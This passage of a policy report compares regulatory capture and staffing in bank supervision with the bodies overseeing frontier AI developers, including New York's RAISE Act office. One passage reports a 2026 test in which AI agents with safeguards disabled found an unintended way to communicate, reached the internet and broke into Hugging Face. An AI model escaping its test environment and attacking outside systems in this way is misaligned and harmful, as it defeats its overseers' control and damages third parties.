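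Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared the two explanations using about 34,000 résumés of people who had worked for an American bank regulator, taken from a professional networking site. They compared the number of moves between regulators and private employers with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. When enforcement was intense, more people left for the private sector and more joined the regulators. If leniency earned people jobs, fewer should have left at those times.

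This result counts against a widespread trade in favors, but it is weak evidence about individual examiners. An examiner could be lenient with one bank while the rest of the agency was strict with others. Heavy enforcement also makes banks want people who understand supervisors, however those people behaved in their old jobs. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test is somewhat naive and cannot rule out distortions at a finer level.

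The résumés are better evidence about retention. Of the people who started at a regulator in 1988, 88 percent stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Employees with more education left sooner. Even so, moves between regulators and private employers were less than half as common as job changes within the private sector.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per financial firm rose 24 percent between 2001 and 2015. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their finding that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had at least one such executive or board member.

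When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Investors evidently expected some benefit, which could have been either influence or skill. Skill seems more likely, because in the following quarter the firm's share price became steadier and the firm relied less on borrowed money. These changes did not appear when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Firms with former regulators were also more likely to have a chief risk officer.

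A bank that had already decided to reduce its risks might hire a former supervisor as part of the same plan, so the hiring may not have caused the improvement. A bigger problem is that the researchers could see only public enforcement actions. They found little sign that enforcement became lighter in the two years before or after a hire, and *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* concludes only that any trade in favors was not flagrant. An examiner who wanted to do a bank a favor would probably give it a better confidential rating or leave out a finding, and the study could not detect either.

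### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, did have access to confidential ratings, and they used the fact that state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. For example, the FDIC might examine a bank one year, the state banking department the next, and then the FDIC again. The schedule determines which agency comes, regardless of the bank's condition. If one agency gives lower ratings across thousands of visits, its examiners are probably stricter.

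The study covered 1996 to 2010 and included only banks whose last composite CAMELS rating was 1 or 2. Federal and state examiners alternated examinations, but federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades. State examiners made slightly more than half of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one. Federal and state examiners differed most on the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgment.

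The banks' later troubles suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. The more strictly federal examiners had rated a bank than state examiners had, the more likely its rating was to fall later to 4 or 5. When this gap was one standard deviation larger, roughly a typical difference between banks, the likelihood was 40 percent higher. States with lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Banks did not lend less after federal visits, at least in the short run. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

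They then looked for conditions that went with leniency. The table gives their approximate estimates, each for a change of one standard deviation:

| Condition | How much more lenient state examiners were, relative to federal ones |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | 50% |
| A larger bank | 30% |
| Fewer state examiners moving to jobs in finance | 25% |
| Slower growth in local house prices | 20% |
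| A smaller share of the state agency's budget spent on training | 10% |

State officials seem to have hesitated to crack down on local banks when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank's problems are most dangerous. This was the largest effect, and it had nothing to do with anyone's career. The results also don't support the quid pro quo explanation, since states whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were stricter. The paper treats such moves as a sign of able examiners, which is plausible, although states with many finance jobs may differ in other ways too.

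State examiners were also less lenient where more of them had at least five years' experience. But neither the number of examiners per bank nor the agency's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a clear difference. This is the best available evidence that a shortage of expertise makes supervisors more lenient, and it suggests that hiring more people without training them would not solve the problem.

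Poorly trained examiners probably err toward leniency more often than harshness, because an examiner has to find a fault and defend it before lowering a rating, but can leave a good rating unchanged without finding anything.

### Working inside the bank

The evidence on familiarity is mostly testimony. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to examine the New York Fed's performance before the financial crisis. Beim (2014) told the Senate that the assignment was about systemic risk, the danger of trouble spreading through the financial system. He had therefore not set out to look for capture.

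Beim and a team of senior staff interviewed dozens of employees. The resulting 27-page report, which ProPublica describes, remained confidential until a government commission released it in 2011. Some employees believed that supervisors deferred too much to banks and so were slow to find or pursue problems. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim said that senior officials asked him to remove the remark, and that he refused.

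The report also described deference inside the New York Fed, where examiners feared contradicting their superiors, who softened findings to reach a consensus. Such deference can occur in any large organization, so moving examiners out of banks would not necessarily fix it. Beim recommended hiring experts who would argue and rating employees partly on their willingness to speak up.

Carmen Segarra seemed to be such an expert. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, the work of making sure a firm follows the rules. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs from inside the bank, and dismissed her after seven months. In that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

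Some of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012. Goldman agreed, for a fee, to hold shares belonging to the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement early. The New York Fed's senior official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the New York Fed's approval. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, the supervisors did not press the point. One examiner later suggested telling Goldman not to take the examiners' questions as criticism.

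In another meeting, Segarra's boss repeatedly urged her to change her conclusion that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. She refused and lost her job the following week. She sued, and a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether her account was true. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance, not in retaliation. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive.

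The recordings cover only one team, and Segarra, who made them, was in a dispute with her employer. They also suggest that the team may have been cautious because it was unsure of its authority, not because it was fond of Goldman. The New York Fed's top lawyer had warned the senior official against asserting powers that the agency did not have. But according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, former employees had also raised concerns about the team examining JPMorgan.

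Segarra's case fits poorly with the idea that industry experience is the main source of capture. She had worked at Citigroup and other banks, and she used what she had seen there to dispute her colleagues' favorable opinions of Goldman.

In 2013 the OCC invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review how it supervised large and midsize banks. Their report, OCC (2013), praised the staff's knowledge and commitment but noted that some examiners had spent many years at the same bank and might have become too familiar with its middle managers. These examiners might also assume that the bank's controls were adequate because they had nothing to compare them with, so familiarity could weaken their expertise as well as their independence.

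The reviewers recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices and regularly rotating all examination staff. In its reply, OCC (2014) promised to reduce the number of examiners at individual banks, move large-bank examiners to another bank every five years where a city had several, and expand a central group of risk specialists from 21 people to 100. The remaining resident examiners would keep immediate access to the banks' managers and data. Around the end of 2017, a new comptroller, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan to move examiners out of large banks because he considered it impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

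Neither side had measured the effect of working inside a bank. The reviewers spent just over a week on site and relied mainly on documents, interviews and their own experience. Hirtle and colleagues found that extra supervisory hours reduced bad loans, which suggests that close attention does more good than harm, but they did not separate hours spent in a bank's offices from hours spent elsewhere. A better test would be for resident and visiting examiners to assess the same controls separately.

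### Depending on the bank's own explanations

An examiner can be honest and independent of a bank but still be unable to challenge it. The study of alternating examiners gives some indirect evidence of this. State examiners were especially lenient with larger banks, which are harder to understand. They were less lenient with publicly traded banks, whose share prices and credit ratings gave them outside information. But state examiners may also have been lenient because large banks employ more local people and pay higher fees to the state, and because privately held banks are more likely to have local owners.

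None of this evidence is specifically about IT examiners. The résumé study covers agency employees in general, Segarra specialized in compliance, and the 2013 review covered bank supervision as a whole. The management ratings in the study of alternating examiners may partly reflect a bank's technology, but the study did not measure technology separately.

IT examiners are likely to become dependent on the banks they examine, since much of their evidence comes from the bank's own documents and answers. But the FDIC's auditors did not test whether examiners who knew less about technology gave more favorable ratings. The agencies could test this with their existing files. State and federal examiners still take turns examining many banks, often with the same IT work program and rating system. Researchers could compare the IT ratings that state and federal examiners gave, then check whether they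 differed less where examiners had more technical training.

### Remedies and their costs

Rotation limits how long an examiner and a bank's managers work together, and it lets examiners compare banks. The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate the people who lead supervision of large banks about every five years. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, citing a 2024 GAO review, reported that the FDIC rotated its examiners-in-charge but not its case managers, who oversee a bank's supervision between examinations. A case manager could therefore stay responsible for the same large bank for years.

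When examiners rotate, each new one has to learn the bank and at first depends more on its staff for explanations. The 2013 reviewers suggested staggering the moves so that some examiners who know the bank always remain. This is easier with many examiners than with a few specialists.

American law already imposes a cooling-off period on senior bank examiners, who must wait a year after leaving before working for a bank they oversaw. GAO warns that too many career restrictions can shrink the regulator's pool of talent. Lucca and colleagues raise a similar concern in Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, because regulators already have the most trouble keeping their best-educated employees. Given the weak evidence for quid pro quo, a short ban limited to firms the examiner recently oversaw seems easier to justify than a long ban on working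 anywhere in the industry.

When an employee leaves for a bank, an agency can also recheck their work without burdening them, but it has to know where they went. Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020) describes a GAO finding that the FDIC had no process for collecting this information.

Having other people review ratings limits the influence of any one captured examiner. The 2013 reviewers wanted the heads of all the OCC's large-bank teams to present and defend their ratings to one another every year. But Beim found that layers of review at the New York Fed had weakened findings. Review is more likely to help if reviewers examine decisions to soften or drop a finding as carefully as decisions to make one.

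Finding out whether managers overruled an examiner requires a record of what the examiner originally concluded. In 2019 GAO found that OCC examination teams did not have to document the internal discussions behind important decisions, and had to delete drafts of key documents. GAO made nine recommendations, including better records. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three. GAO also found that the OCC judged its own risk of capture only by the tone of its media coverage and how much it rotated its examiners. Neither measure would show that managers were overruling examiners.

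GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its system for managing the risk of capture across the program that supervises the largest firms. The Federal Reserve replied that it was already managing this risk effectively.

A second agency can provide a more independent check, but only if it is competent. Many state-chartered banks used to face both state and federal examiners in every cycle. In the 1990s the examiners began taking turns, and these banks' ratings became more generous than those of similar banks under purely federal supervision. Taking turns saved money but reduced the influence of the stricter examiners.

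The last choice is who pays for supervision. The OCC and the state agencies charge the banks they supervise, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations. Fees give an agency a reason to please banks that can switch to another supervisor. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after the OCC increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve criticized some of Countrywide's loans. The evidence on whether fees themselves make supervisors lenient is ambiguous. State examiners were more lenient with large banks, which pay the most, but they also had other reasons to be lenient with them.

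An agency that relies on public money avoids this problem but is more exposed to budget cuts and political pressure. A compulsory fee would probably be better for an AI supervisor, if the law sets the amount and developers cannot choose their supervisor.

### Signs of capture in AI oversight

There is much less research on capture in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry gained influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven said officials might defer to people in the industry because of their status.

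These are experts' opinions rather than measurements of influence. They are also mostly about writing laws and rules, because the United States had almost no ongoing supervision of AI developers in 2024. But control of information and deference to status closely resemble the problems that bank supervisors described.

People have moved in both directions between AI developers and government institutes. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took a senior research post at the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year, under a temporary ban on lobbying the British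 government.

These moves show that both institutes drew senior technical staff from the companies whose models they tested. They are not evidence of favors, and a few prominent names do not show how common such moves are. Former officials may also have only a small number of developers to work for, whereas a bank examiner has thousands of possible employers. An official who offended one or two developers could therefore lose access to a large share of the best private jobs.

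Outside evaluators depend on developers in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits from them. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because METR had received confidential information. METR said this was not true of its other reports.

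Disclosing the condition let readers take it into account, and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. But an evaluator may hesitate to publish a harsh report if the developer could refuse access to its next model. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids the conflict of interest faced by consultants whom banks hire to review them, but it still depends on the developer for access. A public agency with a legal right of access and its own computing budget would be less exposed to this pressure.

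### Should an AI supervisor hire from the industry?

An agency could try to prevent capture by refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a frontier developer. The strongest objection is that few other people have trained or tested the largest models. Without that experience, the agency's examiners would have to ask the developer what a test result meant, and would then depend on the firm they were supposed to judge.

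The bank evidence mostly supports this objection. Better-trained and more experienced examiners were stricter, and agencies whose staff could find jobs in finance were not more lenient. The 2013 reviewers thought the OCC should bring in private-sector experts faster, partly because specialists could recognize risky practices more readily. But banking has many firms and long-established agencies. A new AI agency that hired most of its staff from two or three developers could adopt their assumptions about which risks matter, even if everyone acted honestly.

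The agency could hire from developers and restrict what those employees work on. They would have to sell any shares in AI companies, which could be difficult if the shares did not trade publicly, and stay out of decisions about their former employer for a set period. The second restriction would strain a small agency. If 4 of its 11 specialists came from the same developer, only 7 could examine it. The agency would therefore need to recruit from several companies, universities and independent laboratories, and train some specialists who had never worked for a developer.

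## Who oversees frontier AI developers now, and with what staff and powers?

As of December 2026, the government bodies that know most about testing frontier AI models have little or no legal power over their developers. California and New York have passed laws that bind these developers, but neither state tests models. The European Union's AI Office has legal authority to test a model and make its developer fix it. New York is the closest comparison with banking because it put its AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks.

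### Institutes that test models by invitation

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether users can get around a model's safeguards. Developers often give them access to a model before releasing it. By the end of 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models.

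In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The OCC had roughly as many IT specialists in 2015, but they covered more than 1,500 banks, while the institute concentrates on a handful of developers. The institute also pays more than most of the British civil service. In 2025 it advertised salaries of up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000) for its most senior technical jobs, more than half of which was a special allowance on top of an ordinary government salary.

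The government set up the institute without passing a law, so a developer can refuse to let it test a model. If the institute finds that a safeguard fails, it can tell the developer and perhaps publish the result, but it cannot order the developer to fix it. The NCUA has a similar problem with credit unions' technology vendors, some of which have refused to let it examine them. AI developers have more reason to cooperate, because they get free testing from specialists who work with the government's security agencies. That reason would be weakest for a developer that expected a bad result.

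The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

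CAISI has had much less money than the British institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Federal pay rules cap most salaries at a little under $200,000, well below what a leading developer pays an experienced researcher. Like the British institute, CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or fix one.

### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the framework was nearly final, but that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models would count as frontier models, and whether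 companies could really decline to take part.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

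The withdrawal shows that the federal government can stop a model even though CAISI cannot. But an export control is a poor substitute for supervision because it does not give officials a routine way to inspect a developer, find a weakness early or check a repair. The FDIC was in a similar position until Congress gave it powers less drastic than ending a bank's deposit insurance.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the federal reviews work. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Bank examinations are also confidential, but congressional auditors can read the files, and the laws that authorize the examinations are public.

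### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the sections of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Developers' duties under those sections began in August 2025, and the act allowed the Commission to enforce them from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, mainly rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose changing the August 2026 date. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

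Under the act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model's source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

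These powers are closer to a bank supervisor's than those of any other body described here, but the act does not set a regular examination cycle or a rating scale. The office's authority also depends on a company placing a model on the European market, so the office has less authority over a model that a developer uses only internally.

The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 employees. That figure included lawyers, economists, policy staff and people working on research and industrial policy, so far fewer could evaluate a frontier model. The office recruited its first technology specialists as contract staff on the EU's standard pay scales, so it has less room than the British institute to compete for them. It can hire outside experts for a particular evaluation, but its own staff must know enough to choose those experts and check their work.

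### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

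The emergency office mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Under the law, it receives reports on AI but gains no power to examine a developer, test a model or order a repair. A developer may have to pay a fine for breaking the law, but it complies if it reports honestly on a model, even a dangerous one. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

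### New York puts its office inside a bank supervisor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, copies much of California's law. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York also created an office to administer the requirements, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the act's other provisions a marked departure from California's.

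The amendment, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, places the office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), where it reports to the superintendent. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

DFS examines banks and insurers, and in 2014 it penalized the consulting firm PwC for softening a report about a Japanese bank. It also enforces its own 2017 cybersecurity rule, which requires financial companies to report serious cyber incidents to it within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents. DFS already treats frontier models as a risk to the companies it supervises. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* describes a DFS warning that the launch of a powerful new model may require banks and insurers to update their cyber risk assessments.

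The department has also built a specialist team before. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026), then the acting superintendent, told lawmakers that DFS had tripled the number of people overseeing virtual currency companies while she ran that work. She did not give the team's size.

The AI team is part of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Asrow described DIGIT in February as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", which sounds more separate than the arrangement in the RAISE Act. The difference could matter because the AI team can learn how to question a company and document a finding from the department's examiners if it works closely with them, but may have to learn these things for itself if it shares only their building and payroll department.

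### What New York can demand from developers

The law covers companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It puts most of the duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

| Duty | Who must do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish important changes within 30 days |
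| Publish a report on a new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the office summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the office | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
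| File a statement of ownership and contacts | Large developers | Every two years, or sooner after a significant change |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Besides the companies, the office can get information from members of the public, who can also report incidents, and from whistleblowers, through a portal that the state attorney general publicized in September.

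The office must review developers' incident reports and, starting in 2028, send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized information about those incident reports. It can write rules to carry out the law and consider requiring further reports, for example about what happened after an incident. But the law does not empower it to visit a developer, test a model, rate a company's safety practices or order a repair. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the law does not expressly give the office a right to read them.

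The arrangement resembles the FDIC's 2005 questionnaire for banks, but FDIC examiners visited the bank afterward and could check its answers. DIGIT would have to rely on what a developer wrote, unless it used its rulemaking power to ask for much more detail. Even then, it could ask for test results but could not repeat the tests.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. A theft discovered before anyone had misused the model would probably not qualify, and by the time it did, officials would have lost their best chance to prevent the harm.

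An incident in July 2026 shows another difficulty. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

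If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, such an incident would qualify only under the law's provision on deception. The developer would have to conclude that the model had used deceptive techniques to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The provision also excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking but not an escape onto the internet, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies. DIGIT might still learn of the episode from the quarterly summaries, but up to three months late and in the company's own words.

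Narayan suggests sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act allows the office to share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, and protects the shared documents from public disclosure. Sharing them would take little effort and would avoid duplicating work, as the bank agencies did when they shared examinations of data centers. However, other states would learn only what the developer had written down.

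### Who enforces the New York law

DIGIT can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing its ownership statement or not correcting false information in it. The attorney general handles more serious violations, including false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to report an incident. The maximum penalty for these is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 percent of a large developer's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face these penalties.

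The attorney general can also sue a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework. A developer that commits to outside testing before every major release, for example, could be sued for skipping a test. But because developers write their own frameworks, they can reduce this risk by promising less or using vague terms such as "appropriate testing". A careful company with a detailed framework may therefore face more legal risk than a careless one with a short framework.

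On November 17 New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she had chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring staff. The attorney general can use subpoenas to investigate a company that may have broken the law, while a bank examiner can ask to see a bank's records without suspecting a violation.

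### New York's first AI staff

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Marc Gilman will oversee the law's rollout as deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His experience is useful for writing procedures and reviewing companies' filings, but the office will need other people to judge whether a developer's test of a model was sound.

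Job advertisements from the New York State Department of Financial Services show that it intends to hire AI experts. *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* describes a deputy director who would lead a team of AI experts, analysts and project managers. Two assistant directors would work under the deputy. *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) puts one in charge of the AI experts. *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) puts the other in charge of systems, budgets, staffing and contractors. None of the three advertisements gives the number of experts.

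Both assistant director jobs pay between $127,507 and $160,911, plus $4,000 in and around New York City. The experts who report to the policy director will probably earn less than their manager, and therefore much less than the British institute's most senior technical staff. The jobs require ten years of relevant experience, though a doctorate can replace seven of those years. The department does not sponsor work visas, which rules out many foreign researchers in a field that depends heavily on them.

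The office has some flexibility in staffing. The department can appoint and dismiss the assistant directors at its discretion, so it need not rank candidates by a civil service examination. The office may also buy some expertise from outside, since its operations director is responsible for contractors.

The office may find it harder to recruit staff than to fund itself. Large developers must pay its direct and indirect costs in proportional shares, though the law does not specify the basis for those shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. A developer cannot avoid the charge by choosing another supervisor unless it stops building, offering and running its models in New York. This prevents the kind of competition among regulators for fee-paying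 banks that let Countrywide move to one it preferred.

Registration opened on November 10, the same day Hochul announced a $55 million research center on AI safety at Binghamton University. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the center's researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, open to manipulation or capable of producing dangerous results. SUNY, the state university system that includes Binghamton, describes it as an academic center for basic technical research. The center could train future staff for DIGIT and advise the office on tests, but the RAISE Act does not give it access to developers' unreleased models.

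The federal government may challenge the law before the office has had much time to show results. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force set up to sue states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility". The uncertainty makes hiring harder, because a specialist may hesitate to leave a secure job for an office that a court could soon weaken.

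### Private evaluators

Private organizations do some of the testing that governments cannot. METR measures how long and difficult a task an AI model can complete by itself, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Neither has a legal right to examine an unreleased model, so both need an invitation from the developer. The developer also decides how long they have, which version they see and whether they can read the model's internal reasoning.

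State laws put only mild pressure on developers to bring in outside evaluators. In New York and California, a large developer must describe its approach to outside assessment in its safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that none were involved. The EU goes further with a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available.

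A bank that fails a test attack under the EU's financial rules must give its supervisor a plan to fix the weaknesses. No comparable authority backs private evaluators of AI models. They can warn the developer, and they can also warn the public if their agreement with the developer allows it.

### What developers want Congress to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal oversight in June 2026. They differed most on what should happen when a model fails a test. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also objected that most of what the plan needed did not yet exist, including definitions of the risk thresholds and organizations able to assess models, so policymakers would have to build much of it.

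Anthropic instead compared its plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also have developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and have at least one independent evaluator review them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that developers would publish the reports at least every six months and that the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer.

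An evaluator has a financial tie to the developer that pays it. Anthropic therefore proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that developers could not shop for the most lenient one. This is worth doing, but the 2011 foreclosure reviews suggest that evaluators would also need clear instructions.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models to give safety work time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to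 help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Evaluators inside laboratories would resemble the resident examiners at large banks. They could see unreleased models and talk to the engineers, which neither DIGIT nor California can insist on. They might also grow too familiar with the company. The proposed 60-day wait would be too short for a test comparable to those done on banks. Under European rules, the attack stage alone of a test on one bank's systems lasts at least 12 weeks. Automated tests of a model can run much faster, but fixing a weakness and testing again also takes time.

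Critics have questioned Amodei's motives as well as the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition encourages companies to take risks, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply. But that risk is a better reason to let public officials write the tests and choose the evaluators than to have no tests, which would leave the same companies in charge of their own safety.

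On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

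That standard is much harder to meet than the one bank examiners face. Even under the stricter 2026 rule, an examiner can issue a formal finding if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. An official who had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent might not be able to do so until it was too late to prevent it. The draft would be stronger if it let officials demand smaller repairs on less evidence, though there is a case for a high standard when they block a product that may be worth billions of dollars.

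The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal system was at least as strict. The company said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. Depending on the new wording, a federal law could preserve New York's office, limit it to matters the federal government does not regulate, or leave it with nothing to do.

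In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill focused on one safeguard. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down an AI system. An examiner could check this requirement more easily than a general duty to be safe, for example by watching the developer shut down a test copy. But the bill would not help officials decide when a shutdown was necessary, and it could do little about stolen copies of a model.

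### Testing models and supervising companies

Of the existing bodies, only the AI Office has the legal power to test a model, demand a developer's records and order a repair.

| Body | Tests models? | Can require information from developers? | Can require a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, with the developer's consent | No | No |
| CAISI (United States) | Yes, with the developer's consent unless the model is public | No | No |
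| US Commerce Department, using export controls | Through CAISI | Not through routine examinations | Indirectly, by forcing a model's withdrawal |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by itself or through appointed experts | Yes | Yes, with fines |
| California | No | Only the reports set by law | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's DIGIT | No | Reports set by law, and more if it writes new rules | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
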